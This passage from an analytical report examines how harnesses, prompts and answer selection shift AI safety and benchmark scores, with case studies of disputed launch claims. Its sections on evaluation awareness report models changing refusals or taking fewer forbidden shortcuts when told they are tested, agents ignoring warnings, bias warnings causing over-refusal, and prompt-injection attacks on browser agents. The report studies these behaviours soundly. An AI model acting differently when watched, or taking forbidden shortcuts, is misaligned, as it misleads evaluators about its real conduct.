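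### Opposite effects on sycophancy

On the sycophancy questions, the five models' average rate of independent answers barely changed, from 33.8% with plain requests to 34.2% in map-reduce. But a company that relied on the average would badly misjudge the effect on Opus, which fell by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and on Llama 4, which rose by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Gringras looked for a reason in the sub-questions the models wrote. When these mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer agreed with the user 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% otherwise. Opus included such details in half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama 4 in about a quarter. A model that splits up a question more thoroughly might therefore pass on more of the pressure to agree. But this is only a correlation found after the fact, and Llama 4 also had far more room to improve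 because it started at 11%.

Answers that the scoring program could not read also counted as unsafe. In map-reduce, these made up 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers across all the tests. Excluding them reduces Opus's overall drop on those tests from 14.7 to 10.7 points. A formatting fault in a harness can therefore show up in a safety report as unsafe behavior.

### The wording of safety instructions

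In another experiment, Gringras held the harness and the number of requests fixed and varied only how forcefully the instructions told the model to look for a problem. Compared with a plain request, strong warnings about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. Strong warnings about bias lowered BBQ scores in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The mildest instructions changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points, so the extra requests alone did not cause the larger drops.

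The warnings about bias seem to have made the models overcautious. When the passage contained the answer, the models' rate of answering that it could not be determined rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. A developer could use this kind of instruction to gain many points on one safety test while losing points on another that it might not report.

Automated search can also tune safety scores. Gringras cites work by Rosser and Foerster, who used an evolutionary search to find multi-agent harnesses that behave more safely and reported a 79.4% improvement. Developers could use such a search to build a safer product, but if they ship a different harness from the one they tested, customers do not get the improvement.

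### Why harness type explains only 0.5% of the variance

According to Gringras, harness type explains 0.5% of the variance in the safety results, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. In the coding experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the harness accounted for most of the variance, but the two findings do not necessarily conflict because they are shares of different totals.

Gringras measured variation among single answers, each either safe or unsafe. About 73.7% were safe, so the total variance is 0.737 × 0.263, or 0.194. The averages for the four setups (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of 0.00086, which is 0.44% of the total and close to the published figure. Most of the remaining variation comes from differences between questions and from chance. Zhang and colleagues had already averaged each pairing of model and harness over 100 tasks, which removes most of this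 kind of variation from their total.

Both experiments can be put on both scales. For the safety questions, this comparison of average scores uses the five models that took all four tests:

| | Harness share of variance among single results | Harness share of variance among average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.7% | 88% |
| Safety questions | about 0.5% | 29% |

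Changing the harness in the coding experiment moved the average by ten points, yet on the first scale the harness looks almost irrelevant there too. The 0.5% is therefore not evidence that harnesses have little effect on safety.

A real difference remains on the second scale. Zhang and colleagues chose models of nearly equal ability, while the models in the safety experiment were further apart. The tasks also differed in length. A coding agent could take up to 50 steps, and the harness might lose information or catch an error at each one. Most of the safety questions needed only one answer, so a harness that gave the model the whole question had little opportunity to change the result. Harness effects may be larger in longer safety tests. Gringras cites a study by Yin and colleagues in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did, across 750 tasks where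 a model acts through a physical or simulated body.

### Cues that reveal a test

A single sentence in the system prompt telling a model that it is being tested can change its safety score. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a 2026 study of 32,170 runs, added a note saying that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review the response and compare it with behaviour in deployment. On one set of harmful requests, the note lowered Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate by 34 points and raised that of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, by 22 points.

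In two later samples from a broader collection of prompts, the effects were in the same directions but were only 5 to 7 points. Four other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no clear response. None of the three statements in the note had a significant effect in any model when tested alone, but in Opus and Qwen3 their small effects added up to roughly the effect of the whole note.

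Models may be able to tell that a prompt is a test even without a note. Apollo Research has published a collection of prompts that people labelled as either evaluations or ordinary use. The six models refused the evaluation prompts 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often, and the difference was significant for five of them. The two kinds of prompt also differ in length and format, so the models may have reacted to those differences rather than to signs of a test.

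This study warrants caution. LessWrong, the forum where the author submitted it, automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models. The author also initially attributed Qwen3's 22-point shift to the model identifying the test as a test in its reasoning, but that explanation failed in a fresh sample. However, the author preregistered the later experiments and released the data.

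Other work makes the opposite reactions less surprising. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined what Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, wrote in its reasoning about being tested. The model complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning described a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the request as a test of its boundaries. A note that mentions safety researchers could suggest either interpretation. The reaction also depends on training. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared evaluation and deployment framings and found only one model family, OLMo-3, whose instruction-trained version refused more under the evaluation framing. The same model showed the opposite pattern before instruction training.

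Telling an agent that it is being evaluated can also change its safety score. *WARP* tested browser agents against attacks that hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. On the DoomArena benchmark, telling the agent that it was in an evaluation lowered the attackers' success rate by 10.9 points, while an unrelated note of the same length did not lower it. An evaluator who mentions the test for an innocent reason, such as to explain why an account is fake, could therefore make the agent look more secure than it would be in use.

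peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often models took a forbidden shortcut in a task designed to tempt them. One line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. peralice ran this comparison in a single environment over a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If it holds up, the same sentence in a test prompt would have been almost harmless with one model and would have hidden most of the problem in its successor.

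Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to find out whether it suspected a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that extends to robot control, used a language model to search the reasoning for signs of suspicion and found almost none for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, which is built on the same model as Fable 5.2, it inspected internal activity rather than text. It judged that awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts. The tasks differed, so both results can be right. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

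The system prompt can also influence whether a model suspects it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions about how the model should monitor its own thinking eliminated signs of this awareness in open-weight models, including capable ones. Evaluators who add a general instruction to reflect carefully may therefore affect whether the model suspects a test, as well as how well it reasons.

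### Tests compared with real use

All these experiments compare one artificial setting with another. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) instead compares OpenAI's safety tests with production (real use). It covers long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models studied made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable production situations.

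The tests made the models look worse than they do elsewhere, which is the opposite of the common worry that models behave better in tests. Hsu and Arnesen think the models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective and telling it a wrong one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

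The experiment with stated objectives supports a causal effect on test scores, but the comparison with production is less certain. Real situations may differ from their matched tests in ways that make the right decision easier, and OpenAI has an interest in concluding that its tests exaggerate misconduct. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every model hides bad behaviour during tests. peralice's result with Fable 5.2 is in the opposite direction, so evaluators cannot correct for awareness by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

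The usual remedy for evaluation awareness is to make tests more like real use. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends this, along with keeping information about evaluations out of training data and suppressing the awareness directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment among its methods, with fixed tests and monitoring. A realistic test needs the product's harness and system prompt as well as realistic tasks, so its results also reflect the developer's own protections.

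### Whether a protective system prompt is part of the tested system

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a harmful propensity could fall more than a hundredfold under the protections of its production harness and system prompt.

The case for including the prompt is strong when testing the developer's own product. Customers normally cannot remove the prompt, so a test without it would overstate the risk they face.

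But many people use the same model without that prompt. Companies whose software sends requests to a model through its API usually write their own system prompts, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use any prompt or none. Neither group can infer much about the systems they will run from a low rate of misconduct under the developer's prompt.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 0.01% of runs with the prompt and in 1% without it, and a tenth of all runs take place without it. The weighted average is

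0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%

This is about eleven times the rate in the protected product. The unprotected tenth of the runs would produce 92% of the harmful actions. A developer that published only the 0.01% rate would leave out most of the harm, even though that rate is accurate for most runs.

Some API customers surely add their own protections, and developers can argue that testing the bare model therefore overstates the danger. But customers' instructions vary in quality and may conflict with other parts of the prompt. Gringras points out that current APIs offer a single slot for the system prompt. Safety instructions have to share it with the instructions that run the harness, and nothing marks the safety instructions as taking priority. In a pilot with a harness called the Recursive Language Model, which lets a model send parts of a task to further model calls, none of those calls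 carried the original system prompt, so most of the work could be done without a customer's safety instructions, even good ones.

It is reasonable to test a model both with and without the developer's prompt when people can use it both ways. Someone choosing the finished product needs the score with the prompt, while someone building on the API needs the score without it, and preferably one with a typical customer's prompt too. For open weights, the score without the prompt should carry the most weight, because the developer can't enforce a prompt after release.

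A protective prompt can prevent harm the user does not want, such as an agent damaging a system outside its task. People who want the model to cause harm will omit the prompt if they can, or replace it with one that encourages the harm. The worst plausible setup for tests of deliberate misuse through an API or with open weights therefore has no protective prompt, even if nearly all ordinary customers use one.

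## Published scores whose setup was disputed

Since 2023, researchers and journalists have repeatedly challenged the scores that AI companies announce with new models. Most of the disputes were about the setup rather than the arithmetic. They involved unusual prompts, methods of choosing among many answers, companies' own harnesses, or versions of the model that customers could not use.

### Gemini Ultra on MMLU

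In December 2023, *Introducing Gemini* reported that Google's new model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It called Gemini Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on the exam, whose creators estimated expert performance at 89.8%. The best earlier result was 86.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-4.

OpenAI had obtained its 86.4% with "5-shot" prompting, in which five sample questions with answers come before the real one. Google used a more elaborate method for its 90.0%. The model answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the answers agreed, Google used the most common one. Otherwise, it used the answer the model gave without written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement for each model using a separate set of questions.

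The technical report, Google's *Gemini*, gives results for GPT-4 with this method too, and an appendix breaks down the gain. Together they provide a small crossed comparison, in percentages of correct answers:

| | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five sample questions | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Direct answer | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0 | about 87.3 |
| The same, with the fallback to a direct answer | 90.0 | 87.3 |

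Gemini leads in only the last row. The fallback added five points to Gemini's score and almost nothing to GPT-4's. Applying Google's method to both models leaves Gemini 2.75 points ahead, most of the 3.6-point gap in the announcement. When both models are given five sample questions, GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points. The claim about human experts also depends on the fallback, since Gemini scored 85.0% without it.

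In its announcement, Google said that a "new benchmark approach" let Gemini think more carefully about difficult questions. In early 2024, Google's product page labelled GPT-4's score as 5-shot and included a footnote saying that tests of earlier models had used different prompting techniques. The comparison using the same prompting method for both models was in the technical report.

Within days, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* called Google's comparison of the two models flawed, and The Decoder described Google's message as "somewhat misleading". Jeff Dean, a senior Google scientist, replied that the technical report compared the models on equal terms and that Gemini still scored higher with the 32-answer method.

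Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner at the time, responded with its own tuned prompt. *Steering at the Frontier* adapted a method that Microsoft researchers had developed for medical questions, which also combines several answers. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five model calls per question and 89.56% with 20. A further version, which weighed the model's confidence in each answer, reached 90.10%. Microsoft said the whole effort took a couple of days. The 0.06-point lead over Gemini is too small to matter, but GPT-4's 2.8-point gain over its score with Google's method is informative. Google had used the same procedure for both models, but it suited Gemini better, and Google's engineers had no reason to look for the one that suited GPT-4 best.

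Microsoft also found large differences with very simple prompts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Google had measured GPT-4 at 52.9% with four sample problems, just behind Gemini's 53.2%. Microsoft reported 68.4% with no sample problems. Some of that difference may come from a newer version of GPT-4 or from how each company marked the answers.

### Grok 3 and 64 answers per question

xAI introduced Grok 3 in February 2025 with a score of 93.3% on that year's AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The exam was a week old, so the model is unlikely to have seen the questions in training. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) attributes the score to the company's "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", which means that the model answered every question 64 times and its most common answer counted.

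Consensus can raise a score a lot when a model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Suppose it answers a question correctly in 40% of attempts and gives any particular wrong answer in at most 10%. A single attempt scores 0.4 points on average. In 64 attempts, the right answer appears about 26 times and the most common wrong answer about six times, so the consensus is almost always right and scores 1. If the model usually makes the same mistake on a question, the consensus is almost always wrong, even though a single attempt would occasionally succeed. Customers could use the method too, since it doesn't need the answer key.

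According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, an OpenAI employee objected that people were comparing these scores with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini. The figures below are percentages:

| | One attempt | Consensus of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6 | |

With one attempt each, o3-mini beats both of xAI's models. The order of xAI's two models also depends on the method, since the smaller one does better with a single attempt. These differences are less reliable than they look. The o3-mini score came from MathArena, an independent site that averaged results from two AIME papers with 15 questions each, so its lead over Grok 3 is about three questions in 30.

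xAI had published the single-attempt scores in the same announcement, so readers could make the matched comparison themselves. The label was less clear for other tests. In the announcement's text it accompanies the AIME result, while the next sentence gives 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench without it. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the computation behind the higher scores on such tests as unspecified.

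Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, defended the comparison by saying that the company had followed OpenAI's own practice. Data Phoenix thought the precedent was a poor match because OpenAI had given the extra attempts to its older model, o1, and published the resulting consensus scores to show that o3-mini could beat them with one attempt. xAI's other results were a better defence. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode outperformed o3-mini (high) on GPQA, LiveCodeBench and the previous year's AIME.

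### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In its Grok 3 announcement, xAI also cited a rating of 1402 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their matchups. xAI said an early version of Grok 3 had topped the site's leaderboard under the codename "chocolate".

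Two months later, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as a downloadable model. Meta advertised its performance-to-cost ratio, citing "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it behaved differently from the model on the leaderboard. Interconnects' *Llama 4* notes that the difference persisted even with Meta's recommended system prompt, concludes that the leaderboard entry was a different model, and calls the results "fake".

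Meta entered the model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that this name was accurate and that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. But the article found no notice that the result did not apply to the downloadable version, although the words "experimental chat version" might have led a careful reader to suspect this.

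Within days, LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental model's answers in these were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then rated the downloadable version, which AiNews reports placed below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

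Meta told reporters that it often experiments with different variants and that this one was optimised for chat. That explains why the model existed, but it does not support the claim about cost, because Meta reported the performance of one model and offered customers another. If the experimental model's answers were longer, they would also have cost more to produce.

heise online doubted that the rating was worth much in any case, since it depends on who votes and what they like. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats the 1417 as a marketing claim and keeps it apart from the benchmark results in Meta's technical documentation.

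### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its forthcoming model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark created by Epoch AI. Most rival models scored around 2%. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own result for o3, which was close to 10%.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* gives two reasons why the scores might differ. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model in December, and the number of problems in FrontierMath had changed since then. The new problems probably don't explain the whole difference. If Epoch AI had only added problems, and o3 had failed all of them, at least 60% of the later set would have to be new for the score to fall from 25% to 10%.

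The two tests may also have differed in how much computation the model could use. Taking the consensus of 64 answers raised Grok 3's AIME score by 16 points, about as much as the gap between the two o3 scores. Access to tools can also affect scores. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* cites a score of 32% for o3-mini (high) with tool assistance, which is higher than either score for the larger o3. That test may have used different problems, so the comparison cannot show how much the tools contributed.

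Both o3 scores can be correct, because several things changed at once. Finding out how much of the difference came from the model would require running the December and released versions on the same problems with the same tools and budget. Outsiders cannot do this without access to the December version.

TechRepublic advised readers to check version numbers and did not treat the case as a reason to distrust benchmarks. The lower score was more useful to a customer in April because it came from a model they could use. The higher score may still have been a fair early sign of what OpenAI's methods could achieve with a less restricted model or budget.

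### Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified

The dispute over xAI's Grok 4 is mainly about the harness. Zhang and colleagues list its SWE-bench Verified score as 58.6% in SWE-agent, a public harness from academic researchers, and 72–75% in xAI's own harness, a gap of 13.4 to 16.4 points. The size of the gap is approximate because they give a range for the higher score and took the figures from reports by the testing company Vals AI and by Anthropic, a competitor of xAI.

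Epoch AI's comparison of harnesses on the same benchmark showed that a gap of this size is not unusual. xAI's engineers may have elicited real ability that SWE-agent did not, perhaps because they knew how Grok 4 had learned to edit files or call tools. They may also have used a larger budget, or tuned the harness to the 500 tasks.

SWE-agent is not a neutral baseline either. Marie notes that its designers' many choices raised the same GPT-4 Turbo model's score by 10.7 percentage points. A harness developed this way could suit OpenAI's models better than xAI's, in which case 58.6% would understate Grok 4's performance relative to its rivals.

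Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and withdrew its support in February 2026. Some of the benchmark's tests reject correct repairs for missing requirements that the task never states, such as a particular function name. These faults lower scores in any harness, but a team that tuned its harness on these tasks could learn to satisfy the hidden requirements. There is no evidence that xAI did so.

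Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* raises other objections to xAI's launch charts. Two of them included results with Python for the AIME and HMMT, competitions that students take by hand. The objection is that Python changes what the exams measure, so a clearer label would not resolve it. xAI also did its own grading of the model's answers to a third competition, the USAMO, without much transparency. Epoch AI's reviewer called some of the charts misleading but said these problems did not undermine the overall conclusion about Grok 4.

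### What differed and how the developers stated it

The five cases involve different parts of the configuration, and the developers were not equally open about them:

| | What differed | How the developer stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Prompt and answer selection | Fully in the technical report, briefly in a footnote on the product page |
| Grok 3 | Answer selection and budget | By a technical label, with single-attempt scores also published |
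| Llama 4 Maverick | Model version | By the word "experimental", without a warning that the download was different |
| o3 | Model version and problem set, possibly budget | The released version came months after the announcement |
| Grok 4 | Harness, possibly budget | Unclear |

Google and xAI both published what a reader needed to redo the comparison, but in different places. xAI put the Grok 3 label in the same sentence as the score, though only readers who knew the term would understand it. Google put its matched results for Gemini in a long technical report. Meta disclosed that its model was experimental but left out the fact that mattered most to people who planned to download it.

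The disclosures also affected how quickly outsiders could correct the comparisons. Critics of Gemini and Grok 3 could use the developers' own numbers without running new tests. Critics of Llama 4 had to wait until LMArena rated the released model. Epoch AI published its o3 result nearly four months after OpenAI announced the model.

### The launches of 2026

By 2026, launch announcements often included more notes about their scores. Ganhotra describes an asterisked note in OpenAI's April announcement of GPT-5.5 about evidence that models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic added a similar footnote to its results for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra objects that the companies knew enough to qualify these scores but kept publishing them.

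Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026), a pseudonymous blog post, examines the table that xAI published in August with Grok 4.6. In a footnote, xAI said it used the best self-reported or publicly available score for each competitor. This rule favours the competitors, which had the top score on seven of the ten benchmarks. But it does not make the setups equal, because each company's best score may come from a different harness and budget.

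The September launches of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 raise the same problem. Marie traced the sources of the numbers in the launch tables. Google stated on its methodology page for Gemini 3.8 Flash that competitors' results came from their developers unless otherwise noted. For DeepSWE, Google used DataCurve's public leaderboard. Meta took its competitors' DeepSWE scores from the same leaderboard, and for other benchmarks it chose among its own tests, official leaderboards and the developers' published figures.

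For GPT-6 Astra, Marie had to infer the sources from the numbers. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 row of OpenAI's table contains the same four scores as Anthropic's table (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3), followed by Google's figure of 19.1 for Gemini. Another row repeats three of Anthropic's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The 67.4% for Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE matches Anthropic's system card. Marie calls this strong evidence that OpenAI imported the scores.

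Copied scores can look like independent confirmation. Anthropic and Google both list 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer. Google took the number from Anthropic, so the two tables contain one measurement between them. Where Meta's figures differ, the gaps can be large:

| | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
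| Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Opus 5 scores well below 40% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's table and well above 40% in Meta's, so a new model that scored 40% would look better or worse than Opus 5 depending on the table. Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol in both, but by 7.3 points in one and 3.6 in the other. Marie suspects that the discrepancies come from differences in the benchmark's revision, harness, tools, budget or scoring, or some combination of these.

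Only some of the discrepancies favour Meta, which published the table. Meta lists a lower score for Anthropic's Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 than Anthropic does, but nearly twice Anthropic's figure on AutomationBench.

Some launches in 2026 included scores on tests that only the developer could run, as well as on public benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and disclosed nothing about how it had built or checked the benchmark. The coding company Cursor led its May announcement of Composer 2.5 with results on its own CursorBench. Outsiders cannot rerun such tests in another harness, as they did with Grok 4, or compare the scores with a second measurement, as Marie did with Opus 5.

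## When undisclosed tuning becomes misrepresentation

Most of the disputed launch scores were correct as numbers. A correct number can still leave readers with a false belief, as when Meta advertised the rating of a model that nobody could download. But tuning a setup is ordinary engineering, and no announcement can list everything about a test, so leaving something out is not automatically misrepresentation. One way to draw the line is an argument with four premises:

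1. Readers take a score under a model's name to reflect an ordinary setup, or one shared by all the models in the comparison.
2. The actual setup changed the result enough to alter a decision they base on it.
3. The people who reported the score knew this or could easily have found out.
4. They did not say so where those readers would see it.

Therefore, the report misleads.

The conclusion follows without the premise about knowledge, because people can mislead others by honest mistake. That premise makes the reporters responsible for the false belief, and the legal standards differ most on this point.

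### Objections to the premises

Developers can argue that readers don't expect an ordinary or shared setup. Coding tests have no standard harness, and even on a multiple-choice exam, Google and OpenAI used different prompting methods. A specialist who reads launch tables every month knows that each company shows its own model at its best, so is not misled.

But someone using the same table to choose a model to build on will probably read the score as a property of the model, one of the three readings that Zhang and colleagues distinguish. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a seller is liable for a claim if one reasonable reading of it is false, even if another is true. The layout of a launch table also encourages the false reading, since comparing numbers across a row makes sense only if the conditions were similar. Still, this premise is a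 claim about what people believe, and researchers could test it by showing buyers a launch table and asking what they think was the same for every model. Without such evidence, it is the least secure of the four premises, and it is weaker for engineers than for the general public.

The premise about decisions faces the objection that hardly anyone picks a model from one benchmark. Companies try models on their own work and look at the price. That is true, but scores often determine which models they try. Whether the setup matters then depends on the size of its effect relative to the published lead. Suppose a developer reports a lead of L points, and its setup gives it an advantage of t points over the setup used for its rival. Under equal conditions the lead would be L − t. A buyer who will pay extra for a lead of at least d points is misled into paying when

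L ≥ d but L − t < d

If a model has a reported lead of three points and a buyer requires a lead of at least two, undisclosed tuning that added more than one point would change the buyer's decision. The gaps between the leading models on SWE-bench Pro are smaller than the effect of changing one model's harness, so tuning could easily decide a purchase between them. It would rarely matter between two models 30 points apart. Many undisclosed details would not change a decision, and reporters do nothing wrong by omitting them.

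Reporters may also say that they could not have known how much the setup contributed. Measuring this properly means running every model in every harness, which takes 25 sets of runs for five models and five harnesses. However, reporters seldom need an exact figure. A team that tuned a harness usually started from an untuned one, so its logs contain a "before" score. A company that copied a rival's score knows that it did so. A team that doesn't know the size of the effect can describe the setup and say that it did not measure it. The objection is stronger when the reporter cannot see the cause, as with the hosting company that never received the reasoning-effort setting in Epoch AI's tests. An evaluator who had no sign of such a fault has done nothing wrong, even though the score is misleading.

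Developers can point out that a headline has no room for a methods section and that anyone can open the technical report. The strength of this defence depends on which parts their audience reads. Most people who compare the numbers will see a note directly under the table, but people who decide from the product page won't see an appendix. Some visible labels are also meaningless to part of their audience, as "cons@64" was to most people who saw Grok 3's scores. A plain note can be short, such as "Our own harness, 64 attempts per question; rivals' scores from their own reports." A developer can't control what journalists leave out when they repeat a score, but it writes its own headline and charts, and it can expect the bare number to spread further than the note.

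### Six hard examples

**A harness that customers also receive.** Suppose a company tests its coding model in the same program it sells. For people who buy the program, the score describes the product, and a test in a bare academic harness would be less informative. API customers don't get this harness, so for them the score may be too high. Even the program's buyers may not get the tested configuration if the company used the highest reasoning setting, ten times the default budget or a prompt it never shipped. The company can solve most of this by naming the product and its settings next to the score. It would still mislead readers if it used the score to show that the new model was better than the old one when much of the gain came from an update to the program.

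**Answer selection disclosed in a footnote.** Even a prominent footnote can leave out how the submitted answer was chosen. The models that Wang and colleagues tested averaged about ten points more when the benchmark's own tests, rather than the model, picked which of five attempts to submit. The footnote "best of five attempts" would be true of both scores, but users could reproduce only the lower one, because they do not have the tests. "Most common answer of 64" is much better, because a specialist can tell from it how the company chose the answer and that the method needs about 64 times the computation of a single attempt. Readers who see only a bar chart still need the chart to show the single-attempt score as well.

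**Task-specific hints.** Suppose the prompt for the Django task gives the correct field length, 254. No convention about best effort allows the tester to supply the answer, so the premise about readers' expectations holds. But on a benchmark of 500 tasks, one such hint adds at most 0.2 percentage points, too little to change anyone's decision, so by the four-premise argument the report does not mislead. Most researchers would still object, and rightly, because the report counts a task as solved when the agent did not solve it. The argument covers only harm to a reader's decision, and falsifying a result is wrong even when that harm is negligible. A broader hint, such as advice to check length limits in forms, is harder to judge. It is unobjectionable if the developer ships it to customers and wrote it without looking at the test tasks.

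**A tuned model beside untuned rivals.** A developer's model scores 66% in a plain harness and 72% after two weeks of tuning. A rival's model scores 69% in the plain harness, and the launch table shows 72% against 69%. Because the table is meant to compare the models, it is misleading without a note that only the developer's model was tuned. The developer may not know what the rival's model would have scored after two weeks of tuning, but it should still include the note because it knows that nobody did that work.

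The case is different if the 69% is the best score the rival has published for itself, because each developer has then had the chance to tune the setup for its own model. xAI chose rivals' scores this way in August 2026. OpenAI recommends labelling comparisons of systems in different optimised setups "system-to-system" or "strong-elicitation". Many buyers won't know these terms, so a table for the public should briefly explain them.

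**A dangerous-capability test with a weak harness.** Even an ordinary setup can mislead. Suppose a developer runs every model in the same simple harness and reports that its newest one completes 10% of a set of hacking tasks. A regulator who reads this in a safety report assumes that someone tried seriously to find out what the model can do. More generally, then, the first premise is that readers assume the setup suits the claim. That means comparable conditions for a ranking and strong elicitation for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

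AISI used a simple harness and a small budget to estimate time horizons for hacking, but said that the results were underestimates. The same figures would mislead if a developer presented them as the model's limit, and more so if the developer had already seen the model complete 40% of the tasks in a better harness. A developer could also stop improving its harness as the score neared its own safety threshold, avoid learning that the model had crossed it, and then truthfully deny knowing. That is a good reason for the premise about knowledge to include what reporters could easily have found out.

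**A safety test with a prompt that customers do not get.** A report that discloses a protective system prompt also needs to tell API customers that the prompt does not come with the model. Without that, the disclosure is as incomplete as Meta's word "experimental". If the prompt is part of the developer's own app, the score is right for the app's users, and the report need only limit its claim to them. If the developer wrote the prompt for the test and no product includes it, the score does not describe anyone's actual use. The effect can be large enough to matter to almost anyone, as OpenAI found with its own production protections.

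### Error, negligence, selective reporting and deceit

The same misleading table can result from very different conduct. For example, a launch table might list a model's single-attempt score as 72% when it was actually 64%.

Publishing a wrong figure is an error if someone copied it from the wrong column despite reasonable checks. Gringras made a similar mistake in the safety experiment, where an older Gemini model answered the sycophancy questions, but reported the mistake and excluded those answers. Publishing a wrong figure is negligence if the team had no checks or ignored an obvious warning, such as an eight-point jump overnight. It is deceit if someone knew the figure was wrong and published it so that readers would believe it.

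Selective reporting means publishing only some of the results, such as the best of ten setups or the six benchmarks out of eight on which a team's model wins. The published numbers are usually correct. The term describes what the team did, whereas error, negligence and deceit also concern what it knew or should have known. Selective reporting can therefore be innocent, if the team follows a custom it has never questioned, or deceitful, if the team drops results because they would change readers' minds. It can also be disclosed, as when a team states that its score is the best of ten setups.

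Outsiders can seldom tell these apart by looking at one published score, but a pattern across many scores is more informative. Suppose a company's tables contain ten undisclosed differences in setup, and nine of them favour the company. If each were equally likely to fall either way, the chance of nine or more would be 11/1,024, or about 1%. So the differences probably have a common cause, but it need not be deceit. Engineers who investigate only the disappointing results will produce the same pattern without lying.

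A company's other conduct can help show whether it meant to mislead. Google and xAI both published the figures that critics used against their comparisons. This is some evidence that the companies did not mean to conceal the figures, but not that they presented them carefully. Internal messages would be better evidence, particularly a draft from which someone removed a caveat. A company's response after it learns of a fault is also better evidence. If it leaves a number it knows is wrong on its website, the mistake is no longer just an honest error.

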